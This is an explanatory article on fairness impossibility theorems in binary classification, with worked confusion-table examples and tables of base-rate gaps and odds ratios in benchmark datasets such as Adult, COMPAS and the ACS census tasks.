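# Fairness benchmark datasets and the impossibility theorems: base-rate gaps, experiments and their limits

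## Base rates, fairness criteria and what the impossibility theorems say

In research on algorithmic fairness, the impossibility theorems concern predictions that sort people into two classes, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. They compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as sex or race. If the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than in another, several widely used definitions of fair prediction cannot all hold at once, except in a few special cases. The theorems apply to any method of prediction, including human judgment, because they depend only on counts of who had the outcome and who was predicted to have it.

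Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed rival definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The modern versions of this conflict date from 2016, when a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, set two definitions against each other. Researchers have since examined the conflict on a few public datasets, mostly census, court, credit and education records. The theorems claim less than the word "impossibility" suggests, which matters when interpreting these experiments.

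### The confusion table and the criteria

A classifier predicts a positive or negative outcome for each person. Comparing these predictions with the actual outcomes puts each member of a group in one of four cells, which make up the group's confusion table.

| | Marked positive | Marked negative |
|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Does not have the outcome | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

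The base rate p, which some papers call prevalence, is the share of the group that has the outcome, (TP + FN)/(TP + FP + TN + FN). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier marks positive, FP/(FP + TN). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it marks negative, FN/(TP + FN), and the true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − FNR. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people marked positive who have the outcome, TP/(TP + FP). The selection rate is the share of the group marked positive.

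In lending, "positive" may mean repayment or default, depending on the paper, so the word doesn't imply a good outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in the "Classification" chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning* that switching the convention swaps false positives with false negatives and often causes confusion.

Each fairness criterion requires one or more of these numbers to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds requires equal FPR and equal FNR, while equal opportunity requires only equal FNR. Predictive parity requires equal PPV. Calibration within groups applies to scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. In every group, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 should have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.

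A calibrated score can violate predictive parity. Suppose everyone above the cut-off scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The PPVs are then 90% and 60%, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups.

### Chouldechova's identity

The fairness criteria are less independent than a list of them suggests, because they are calculated from the same four cells of the confusion matrix. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows this with a single equation, which can be derived from the counts in a few lines.

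Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN people have the outcome, and the classifier finds a share 1 − FNR of them, so TP = pN(1 − FNR). The other (1 − p)N people do not have the outcome, so FP = (1 − p)N × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, which gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substitute the first two expressions into the third, cancel N and divide by 1 − p:

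FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome in the group. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the other factors on the right-hand side are equal, so the ratio of the groups' false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds.

In an example with two groups of 1,000 people, the base rates are 50% and 30%, and the classifier has a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 40% in both groups.

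| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| True positives (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| False negatives | 200 | 120 |
| False positives (one for every three true positives) | 100 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 20% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
| Selection rate | 40% | 24% |

People in group A whose true outcome is negative are 2.33 times as likely to be classified as positive as their counterparts in group B. This equals the ratio of the groups' odds of a positive outcome, which are 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. The example does not specify how the classifier works or what information it uses.

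Equalizing the error rates moves the discrepancy to PPV. If group B has the same 20% FPR as group A and its FNR stays at 40%, it has 140 false positives and 180 true positives, so its PPV drops to 56%. The odds that a positive mark is correct are then 3 to 1 in group A and 9 to 7 in group B, which differ by the same factor of 2.33.

The base-rate gap in percentage points does not by itself determine how strongly the fairness criteria conflict. A 20-point gap between base rates of 50% and 30% gives an odds ratio of 2.33, but the same gap between 25% and 5% gives 6.33. Even a small gap can therefore create a substantial conflict when the outcome is rare.

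Groups with different base rates can have equal PPVs, FPRs and FNRs if PPV is 100% in both groups, an exception that people sometimes overlook. The identity then makes both FPRs zero and leaves the FNRs free to match. Such a classifier never wrongly marks anyone as positive, but it can still miss many people who have the outcome. Because of this exception, Barocas and colleagues state their version of the result for classifiers with a nonzero false positive rate.

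The identity follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds exactly in any table of counts where those rates exist, and no dataset could refute it. Researchers can use a dataset to measure the odds ratio and, once someone has chosen a classifier, to find which criterion the groups differ on.

### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for scores that serve as probability estimates. It considers calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome and for people who do not. The balance conditions generalize equal FNR and equal FPR. A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction.

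The short version of their proof again ends in the odds. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, or

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires the same x and the same y in both groups. When the odds differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. For example, suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, and people with the outcome have an average score of 0.7 in both groups. Calibration then requires people without the outcome to average 0.30 in the first group and 0.13 in the second. The ratio of these averages is 2.33, the same as the ratio of the groups' odds.

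Better modelling offers no way around this, because the theorem already grants the procedure the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded features. It also lets the procedure randomize and use group membership. Only features that settle the outcome completely would help. (Kleinberg and colleagues extend the result to conditions that hold approximately.)

When base rates are equal, all three conditions can be met, but a classifier trained on such data may still violate every one of them. The proof that the conditions are compatible in this case gives every person the same score, the common base rate. That score meets the conditions but is useless for telling people apart, though more informative scores that meet them may also exist.

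### Conflicts between pairs of criteria

Barocas and colleagues sort the many published fairness criteria into three types. Independence means the score has the same distribution in every group; for a classifier, this is demographic parity. Separation means that, among people with the same outcome, the score has the same distribution in every group; for a classifier, this is equalized odds. Sufficiency means group membership adds no information about the outcome once the score is known. Calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and a score that satisfies sufficiency can be relabelled so that it is calibrated. For a yes-or-no classifier, sufficiency requires equal PPV and an equal false omission rate, the share of people predicted negative who have the outcome.

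When base rates differ and the outcome is binary, any two of the three types conflict, though not equally badly.

When base rates differ between two groups, no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency, however accurate it is. Independence means that scores have the same distribution in both groups, and sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in either group. If both held, the outcome would occur equally often in the two groups, which contradicts the unequal base rates.

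**Independence and separation.** A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR). When base rates differ, the selection rates are therefore equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier's predictions carry no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank where 33% of 6,000 experienced workers repay their mortgages on time, compared with 10% of 2,000 young workers. The bank's classifier approves 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group. This satisfies both independence and separation, but approving 30% of applicants at random would identify repayers equally well.

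Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues found the conflict between separation and sufficiency, and Matsui Smola and Smola prove that only a perfect score avoids it. The conflict applies when both criteria refer to the same object. One can take a score that satisfies sufficiency and set a different threshold for each group so that the resulting decisions have equal error rates. Barocas and colleagues point out that their proposition does not forbid this. The decisions themselves will then fail sufficiency.

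The theorems above depend on the outcome being binary. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, construct a non-binary case in which separation and sufficiency both hold without perfect prediction. The outcome is in effect a sequence of three coin flips, with a fair coin for one group and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time for the other, and the predictor reports only the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines that number, whatever the group. Sufficiency holds because, given the number, every sequence that fits it is equally likely in both groups. The exception is narrow, and it does not apply to binary outcomes.

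### Which criteria can hold together

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, examined which fairness criteria a classifier can satisfy together, whereas the impossibility theorems identify combinations that it cannot. They considered seven criteria: demographic parity, equal FNR, equal FPR, equal PPV, equal false omission rate, equal accuracy, and treatment equality (equal ratios of false negatives to false positives). They counted a combination as possible if, for a range of unequal base rates, the cells of both confusion tables can still vary over some range.

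All 21 pairs pass this test. Only five of the 35 sets of three pass, and no set of four does. Two confusion tables with fixed base rates together have four free numbers, and each criterion removes one, so a fourth criterion could hold alongside three others only if it already followed from them. Each of the five triples that pass has a simple explanation.

| Criteria that can hold together | What this takes when base rates differ |
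|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal FNR, equal FPR | A classifier that ignores the outcome (TPR = FPR) |
| Equal FNR, equal FPR, equal accuracy | FPR and FNR equal to each other |
| Equal FNR, equal PPV, treatment equality | Any two imply the third |
| Equal FPR, equal false omission rate, treatment equality | Any two imply the third |
| Equal PPV, equal false omission rate, equal accuracy | Positive and negative marks correct equally often |

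The worked example above belongs to the third row because the classifier makes two false negatives for every false positive in both groups. The second row follows from a formula for accuracy, (1 − FNR)p + (1 − FPR)(1 − p), which *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) uses as a variant of Chouldechova's identity. If people with and without the outcome face the same risk of error, accuracy does not depend on the group's base rate.

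Seven pairs are not part of any of these triples. Four of them combine demographic parity with either equal PPV, equal false omission rate, equal accuracy or treatment equality. The other three are equal FNR with equal false omission rate, equal FPR with equal PPV, and equal accuracy with treatment equality. These pairs and the triples are the twelve maximal sets, meaning that no other criterion on the list can be added to any of them.

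Demographic parity and equal PPV can hold together even when base rates differ. This is consistent with the conflict between independence and sufficiency, because sufficiency also requires equal NPV. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%. A classifier could mark 200 people in each group as positive and be right about 150 of them, giving both groups the same selection rate and PPV. Among the 800 people marked negative in each group, however, 350 in the first and 150 in the second would have the outcome, so the NPVs would differ.

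The first row of the table lists a combination as possible, but Defrance and De Bie acknowledge that it leaves an essentially random classifier, and that Barocas and colleagues count it as incompatible for that reason. The researchers agree on the algebra and differ only on whether a useless classifier should count.

### Conflict is not cost

So far this section has treated accuracy only as another quantity to equalize across groups. A separate literature studies how much accuracy, profit or public safety a decision-maker gives up by enforcing a fairness criterion, a loss known as the "cost of fairness". In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues distinguish trade-offs between kinds of fairness from trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, which experiments often conflate.

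A single fairness criterion can reduce accuracy on its own. A perfect predictor selects each group at its base rate, so it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. In the example with 1,000 people per group and base rates of 50% and 30%, equal selection rates require at least 200 errors among the 2,000 people, even if every outcome is known in advance. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, but imposing equalized odds usually reduces accuracy when prediction is imperfect.

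Measuring how much a fairness criterion reduces profit, or sets back some other goal, does not show whether fairness criteria conflict with one another. Barocas and colleagues discuss credit scores for 174,047 people in the United States, assuming that a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns. The original analysis, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, found that one threshold for everyone earned more than thresholds that satisfy equalized odds, which in turn earned more than demographic parity. This ranks the criteria by profit, and the ranking would be just as informative if no two of them conflicted. Likewise, *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports a large trade-off in data on defendants from Broward County, Florida, which measures how much is given up to satisfy fairness criteria.

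PPV is a fairness criterion when compared between groups and a performance measure when computed over everyone, which is probably where much of the confusion comes from. Bell and colleagues describe the impossibility theorem in their abstract as a trade-off between "common notions of fairness and performance", but Chouldechova's identity constrains how PPV, FPR and FNR can differ between groups and doesn't limit overall performance. An experiment that enforces equalized odds and records a fall in accuracy has therefore measured lost performance. To observe the conflict between fairness criteria, it would have to report PPV, FPR, FNR and the base rate for each group.

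## Base-rate gaps in the standard datasets

Fairness criteria conflict more or less strongly depending on the base rates in an experiment's data, and most experiments use the same dozen or so public datasets. The base-rate gap between groups in these datasets ranges from under one percentage point to about thirty. The order of the datasets changes if they are ranked by odds ratio, which governs the conflict in Chouldechova's identity.

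### Which datasets researchers use

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) covers 558 articles on algorithmic fairness published at seven major conferences and a number of workshops between 2014 and June 2021. It documents 226 datasets. Over 100 of them were used in only one article, and nine were used in ten or more. The three most used were Adult, a US income dataset (118 articles), COMPAS (81) and German Credit (35). The other six were Communities and Crime (26), Bank Marketing (19), Law School (17), the face-image collection CelebA (16), the film-rating collection MovieLens (14) and Credit Card Default (11).

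These figures understate total use because the survey covered only selected venues and picked articles by words in their titles. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) searched Google Scholar and found more than 300 fairness papers that used Adult. In *Retiring Adult*, they proposed a set of newer census tasks to reduce the field's reliance on it.

Researchers have adopted the newer tasks but still use the old datasets. In *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025) used fourteen of the older datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, as a single benchmark. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested their models on 132 prediction tasks. They built 120 from the newer census data by combining five outcomes, three protected attributes and eight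 states, and took the other 12 from six older benchmarks.

### What the datasets contain

Most of the descriptions and counts below come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), which covers fifteen tabular datasets.

Each row of the Adult dataset describes a person who answered a US population survey in March 1994, and the task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. It has 48,842 rows, or 45,222 without the incomplete ones, and two thirds of the people are men. The task is the same in KDD Census-Income, which covers respondents from 1994 and 1995 but uses a different definition of income. In that dataset, 6% of people are above the threshold, compared with 25% in Adult. The Dutch Census data describe people in the Netherlands in 2001, and the task is to predict whether they hold a prestigious occupation.

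**Banking.** German Credit covers 1,000 bank customers from 1973 to 1975, labelled as good or bad credit risks. Many papers use it to compare men and women, but Fabris and colleagues cite earlier documentation showing that nobody can reliably determine a customer's sex from the file, so age is the safer protected attribute. Credit Card Default covers 30,000 card holders in Taiwan in 2005, and the outcome is whether they default the following month. In Bank Marketing, the outcome is whether a client of a Portuguese bank signs up for a term deposit after a marketing campaign.

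**Crime.** The news organisation ProPublica released the COMPAS data in 2016. The data cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the usual outcome is re-arrest within two years. A smaller file records re-arrest for a violent crime. Each row of Communities and Crime is one of 1,994 US communities, so a false positive is a community wrongly marked as high-crime. Researchers usually split the communities by whether a scaled measure of their Black population exceeds 0.06. Le Quy and colleagues describe the communities above 0.06 as "dominated" by Black residents, but a threshold that low doesn't show that.

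**Education, work and health.** Law School comes from a 1991 survey of students at 163 US law schools, and the outcome is whether they passed the bar exam at the first attempt. OULAD records whether students at the Open University in England passed their courses. Ricci lists 118 candidates for promotion in a fire department whose promotion exam led to a US Supreme Court case. The Diabetes data come from 130 US hospitals. In the version Le Quy and colleagues analyse, every patient returned to hospital at some point, and the outcome is whether they did so within 30 days.

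*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) adds two image collections to four of the datasets above. CelebA has 202,599 pictures of celebrities. Goethals and colleagues chose wearing earrings as the outcome because the rate differs so much between men and women. Fitzpatrick17k has about 16,000 images of skin conditions, graded by skin tone, with skin cancer as the outcome.

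Ding and colleagues defined five newer census tasks using the American Community Survey (ACS), which about 3.5 million US households receive each year and must answer by law. The last column gives the share of people with the less common outcome, calculated by subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome from 100%.

| Task | People included | Outcome | Records, 2018 | Less common outcome |
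|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Over 16, in work, income of at least $100 | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 36.9% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Under 65, income below $30,000 | Has public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 29.8% |
| ACSMobility | Aged 18 to 35 | Same address a year earlier | 620,937 | 26.4% |
| ACSEmployment | Aged 16 to 90 | Employed | 3,236,107 | 43.3% |
| ACSTravelTime | Over 16, employed | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 43.7% |

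All five tasks record age, race and sex, and researchers can rebuild them for any state and several survey years. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compares fairness methods on all five, with race as the protected attribute. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) turns the same records into ordinary text so language models can make the predictions.

### The base rates

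Most rows in the next table are calculated from the counts and group shares in Le Quy and colleagues' survey. The ACS rows use counts for California from *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), and the two image rows use figures from Goethals and colleagues. Each row lists the group with the higher base rate first, and the record counts include only the groups compared. Rates and gaps are rounded separately.

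| Dataset and outcome | Records | Groups | Base rates | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, California | 725,579 | White, Hispanic | 50.4%, 20.0% | 30.4 | 4.1 |
| Ricci: promotion | 118 | White, non-white | 60.3%, 30.0% | 30.3 | 3.5 |
| Dutch Census: prestigious occupation | 60,420 | Men, women | 62.6%, 32.7% | 29.9 | 3.4 |
| CelebA: earrings | 202,599 | Women, men | 32%, 2% | 29.8 | about 20 |
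| ACSPublicCoverage, California | 277,932 | Black, white | 50.7%, 29.9% | 20.8 | 2.4 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 45,222 | Men, women | 31.3%, 11.4% | 19.9 | 3.5 |
| Law School: passes bar exam | 20,798 | White, non-white | 92.1%, 72.3% | 19.8 | 4.5 |
| ACSIncome, California | 453,336 | White, Black | 50.4%, 32.7% | 17.7 | 2.1 |
| German Credit: bad risk | 1,000 | Up to 25, over 25 | 42.1%, 27.2% | 14.9 | 2.0 |
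| COMPAS: re-arrest | 5,278 | Black, white | 52.3%, 38.9% | 13.4 | 1.7 |
| Communities and Crime: high crime | 1,994 | Above, below the 0.06 line | 11.1%, 0.7% | 10.3 | 17 |
| COMPAS: violent re-arrest | 3,377 | Black, white | 21.1%, 12.0% | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| KDD Census-Income: income above $50,000 | 284,556 | Men, women | 10.0%, 2.5% | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| German Credit: bad risk | 1,000 | Women, men | 35.2%, 27.7% | 7.5 | 1.4 |
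| Fitzpatrick17k: skin cancer | 16,012 | By skin tone | 14% overall | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Bank Marketing: takes deposit | 45,211 | Unmarried, married | 14.1%, 10.1% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| KDD Census-Income: income above $50,000 | 284,556 | White, non-white | 6.7%, 3.2% | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Credit Card Default | 30,000 | Men, women | 24.2%, 20.8% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| OULAD: passes course | 21,562 | Women, men | 69.3%, 66.9% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
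| Diabetes: back within 30 days | 45,715 | Men, women | about 24% in both | under 1 | 1.0 |

The CelebA base rates are calculated from the overall share of people wearing earrings, the share of men and the base-rate gap. For Fitzpatrick17k, Goethals and colleagues give the size of the gap but not its direction, and the odds ratio is about 1.4 either way. The odds ratio of 17 for Communities and Crime is based on 115 high-crime communities out of 1,038 in one group and 7 out of 956 in the other. Three more high-crime communities in the second group would lower it to 12.

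Other papers report different gaps for some of these datasets because they define the outcome differently or keep different rows. For COMPAS, Goethals and colleagues list a gap of 24.6 points, but they use a "low risk" label as the outcome instead of re-arrest.

The size of the base-rate gap in an ACS task depends on which groups are compared. In California, white workers exceed the income threshold 18 percentage points more often than Black workers and 30 points more often than Hispanic workers, so comparing white workers with Hispanic rather than Black workers almost doubles both the gap and the odds ratio. The direction of the gap also depends on the task. White Californians have a higher base rate than Black Californians for income but a lower one for public insurance. Le Quy and colleagues charted California incomes by sex from 2007 to 2019 and showed that a smaller share of women than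 men earned more than $50,000, but they published the chart without the underlying percentages.

### Why points and odds rank the datasets differently

Adult has a gap of 20 points and an odds ratio of 3.5. KDD Census-Income has a gap of 7.5 points, but its odds ratio is 4.3. High incomes are much rarer in the second dataset, so each percentage point changes the odds proportionally more.

The same percentage-point gap also gives a higher odds ratio when the outcome is nearly universal. The gaps in Law School and Adult are within a tenth of a point of each other, but Law School has the higher odds ratio because only 8% of white students fail. The effect also appears within COMPAS, where violent re-arrest has a smaller gap than re-arrest for any crime (9 points against 13) but a larger odds ratio (2.0 against 1.7).

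Neither the gap nor the odds ratio depends on which outcome a researcher calls positive. If the task is to predict failing the bar exam instead of passing it, the gap stays the same size, and the odds ratio is unchanged once the groups are swapped. The ratio of base rates does depend on this choice. White students are 1.3 times as likely as non-white students to pass, while non-white students are 3.5 times as likely as white students to fail.

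The gap in percentage points is the relevant measure when comparing demographic parity with equalized odds, and the odds ratio is the relevant one when comparing predictive parity with equal error rates. The next table shows both cases for Adult and KDD Census-Income, using hypothetical classifiers. The first two rows assume a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5% for both sexes, and the last row assumes a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 40% for both.

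| Held equal | Rate that then differs | Adult: men, women | KDD Census-Income: men, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | Selection rate | 22%, 11% | 11%, 6% |
| TPR and FPR | PPV | 85%, 61% | 57%, 24% |
| PPV and FNR | FPR | 9.1%, 2.6% | 2.2%, 0.5% |

In the first row, Adult has the larger discrepancy, as expected from its larger base-rate gap. In the second row, the PPVs differ by 34 points in KDD Census-Income and only 24 in Adult, even though KDD Census-Income has the smaller base-rate gap. Three out of four women marked positive there would be marked wrongly.

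The last row is less clear-cut because the ratio and the difference between false positive rates rank the datasets differently. Men's false positive rate is 3.5 times women's in Adult and 4.3 times women's in KDD Census-Income, as the odds ratios require, but the difference is 6.5 percentage points in Adult and only 1.7 in KDD Census-Income. A study with a tolerance of five points would treat the KDD error rates as equal and find no conflict there, even though KDD has the larger odds ratio. When an outcome is rare, false positive rates can be low, so even a large ratio between them can be a small difference.

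When nearly everyone has the predicted outcome, the same arithmetic can produce large differences in false positive rates. Suppose a classifier predicts who will pass the bar exam, with a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 5% for both groups in Law School. It would wrongly predict success for 59% of the white students who fail and 13% of the non-white students who fail, a difference of 45 points. If the classifier instead predicts failure, with a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 40% for both groups, it would wrongly predict failure for 1.7% of the white students who pass and 7.7% of the non-white students who pass. The odds ratio between the groups' base rates is 4.5 in both cases. The difference in error rates, measured in points, depends on the base rates, the choice of positive outcome, and the classifier's PPV and FNR.

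So the odds ratio is a better guide than the gap to how unequal PPVs or false positive rates must be in relative terms, though the gap is better for selection rates. If a study measures its error rates in percentage points, the reader needs both base rates, because neither the odds ratio nor the gap is enough.

The two measures should usually give similar results on the ACS tasks, since the less common outcome makes up at least a quarter of the records in all five. They can still differ in a state or group where that outcome is much rarer than it is nationally.

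### Datasets with small gaps

When base rates are equal, the theorems force no conflict, so a dataset with a small gap can serve as a comparison. If a classifier's error rates differ greatly between two groups in such a dataset, the base rates aren't the explanation. Diabetes by sex comes closest, with nearly equal base rates (odds ratio 1.0), followed by OULAD by sex (1.1) and Credit Card Default by sex (1.2). In Credit Card Default, equal PPV and FNR would require men's FPR to be only about a fifth higher than women's, for example 12% against 10%. Fitzpatrick17k is the image dataset with a small gap in Goethals and colleagues' experiments.

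A small gap in percentage points is not enough to make a dataset a reasonable stand-in for equal base rates. KDD Census-Income by race and Credit Card Default by sex both have gaps of about 3.5 points, but their odds ratios are 2.2 and 1.2, so only Credit Card Default is a reasonable stand-in. The gap can also vary by attribute within a dataset. In German Credit, it is small for sex and larger for age.

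Le Quy and colleagues offer a less reliable way to identify such datasets. They fitted a Bayesian network to each dataset, a graph linking features that depend on one another, and looked for a path from the protected attribute to the outcome. They found none in Diabetes or Ricci and concluded that models trained on either could be fair. The base rates do agree in Diabetes, but in Ricci 41 of 68 white candidates won promotion, compared with 15 of 50 non-white candidates, one of the largest gaps in the table.

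Ricci is also unusual because its combined exam score determines who is promoted. Le Quy and colleagues found that a simple model given that score predicted every outcome correctly. Ricci therefore falls under the theorems' exception for perfect prediction, despite its 30-point gap. An experiment on Ricci that finds no conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity provides little evidence about datasets where prediction is uncertain.

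A comparison on datasets with small base-rate gaps also needs a classifier that gives different people different predictions. Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression marked nobody positive on either Diabetes or Credit Card Default, so the groups had equal selection rates, false positive rates and false negative rates regardless of their base rates.

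## How labels, thresholds and filtering change the gap

The base-rate gap in a dataset depends on how researchers prepared the data. They choose the outcome, often by splitting a continuous quantity such as income into two classes, and they choose which rows to keep. Some of the differences between papers that use COMPAS come from mistakes.

### Two labels under one name

For COMPAS, Goethals and colleagues list a gap of 24.6 points, almost twice the usual re-arrest gap of about 13 points for the same 5,278 people. They describe the task as predicting reoffending within two years but list the target as "low risk", a label that 52.1% of the defendants have. About 53% of the defendants had no new arrest within two years, so the 52.1% could refer to either a low-risk rating or no re-arrest.

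Goethals and colleagues almost certainly used the tool's own score category as their target, because it is the only candidate that fits the gap. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) tabulates the scores in the 7,214-person file from which researchers extract the smaller file. There, COMPAS rated 41.2% of Black defendants and 65.2% of white defendants as low risk, a gap of 24.0 points.

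Their figure is therefore a selection rate, the share of a group that COMPAS rates as low risk. A classifier trained on that label learns to imitate COMPAS instead of predicting arrests. When Goethals and colleagues measure how much a fairness criterion lowers precision on this dataset, they are measuring how much it lowers agreement with COMPAS.

### An uneven cutoff in ProPublica's file

ProPublica obtained scores for people screened in 2013 and 2014 and collected their arrest records up to the end of March 2016. Anyone screened after 1 April 2014 therefore had less than two years of records. ProPublica kept those who had been re-arrested and dropped the rest. Barenstein found that this wrongly added 998 people to the 2,253 re-arrested people who belonged in the file. Removing the 998 lowers the two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein also ran a survival analysis, which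 allows for follow-up periods of different lengths, on a fuller set of 10,331 defendants and got 34.2%, much closer to the corrected rate.

The error added about nine points to each group's base rate, so it hardly affected the gap between them. Correcting it lowers the rate from 51.4% to 42.8% for Black defendants and from 39.4% to 30.2% for white defendants, and the gap goes from 12.1 points to 12.6. The gap changes little because the correction removes only re-arrested people and leaves similar shares of them in both groups, 71% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. Such a removal multiplies a group's odds of re-arrest by the share of re-arrested people who remain. If the two shares were equal, the odds ratio would not change. Because they differ a little, it rises slightly, from 1.63 to 1.73.

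The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because the late entries had much the same scores as the other re-arrested defendants. The correction mainly affects PPV, which drops from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The difference between the groups widens from 3.8 points to 6.0, so a study with a tolerance of five points would find predictive parity in ProPublica's file but not in the corrected one.

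ProPublica's smaller file on violent re-arrest has the same uneven cutoff and a second fault. Barenstein notes that ProPublica removed everyone whose new arrest was for a non-violent offence, when these people should count as not having the outcome. The base rates in the file are 21.1% for Black defendants and 12.0% for white defendants. Putting the missing people back, in a rough calculation from the general re-arrest counts, lowers the rates to about 13% and 8%. The gap then shrinks from 9 points to between 4 and 5, and the odds ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.6. The removal affects the gap far more than the uneven cutoff does, because it excluded a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants.

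*Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) gives re-arrest rates of 56% for Black defendants and 42% for white defendants and attributes them to ProPublica's article. ProPublica's two-year file doesn't produce these numbers, with or without the correction. A looser definition of re-arrest may explain part of the discrepancy. Counting arrests at any time before the records end adds 220 people and raises the overall rate from 45.1% to 48.1%. The origin of the figures remains unclear, but the gap and odds ratio they imply are close to the usual ones.

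| COMPAS outcome and file | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest, ProPublica's two-year file | 51.4% | 39.4% | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| Re-arrest, after the usual cleaning | 52.3% | 39.1% | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| Re-arrest, Barenstein's correction | 42.8% | 30.2% | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Re-arrest, as quoted by Morgan and Pass | 56% | 42% | 14 | 1.8 |
| Rated low risk, ProPublica's two-year file | 41.2% | 65.2% | 24.0 | 2.7 |

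The re-arrest rate varies a good deal across the first four rows, but the gap varies very little. Only the change of label in the last row has a large effect on the gap, and it also reverses which group has the higher base rate.

### The income cutoff in Adult

The usual cleaning step for Adult, dropping incomplete rows, barely changes the gap between men and women, moving it from 19.5 points to 19.9. The $50,000 cutoff matters much more. Ding and colleagues found that in 1994 it was at the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States, but at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. The median income was $26,000. The task is therefore to predict who is in the top quarter of earners, a group that includes only about one woman in nine.

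A classifier can look accurate for a group with few high earners by predicting low incomes. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression was right for 92.7% of the women in the Adult dataset, compared with 85% of everyone. Predicting a low income for every woman would be right about 89% of the time.

The public version of Adult records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, so it can't be used to test other cutoffs. Ding and colleagues traced the file to a 1994 supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. They rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 rows that includes each person's income in dollars, and made a series of datasets from it with cutoffs from $6,000 to about $70,000. On each one they trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data. Accuracy and the violations of demographic parity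 and equal opportunity all varied substantially with the cutoff.

Ding and colleagues then applied three methods for enforcing demographic parity. One re-encodes the data before training, another builds the constraint into training, and the third adjusts the decisions of a finished classifier separately for each group. Reaching parity reduced accuracy much more at cutoffs near $25,000 than near $50,000. With the training-time method, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cutoff rose. At the highest cutoffs, so few people had the outcome that estimates of equal opportunity were uncertain, which made the methods hard to compare. They repeated the experiment with equal opportunity as the target, leaving out the re-encoding method because it isn't designed for that criterion, and found much the same pattern.

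Part of this is expected from the base rates alone. At any cutoff, the gap between men and women is the share of men earning more than that amount minus the share of women who do. The gap vanishes when the cutoff is so low that everyone exceeds it or so high that nobody does, and it peaks somewhere between. The odds ratio need not vanish at either end, so moving the cutoff can shrink the gap in percentage points while the odds ratio grows. The conflict involving demographic parity may therefore weaken as the one between predictive parity and equal error rates gets stronger.

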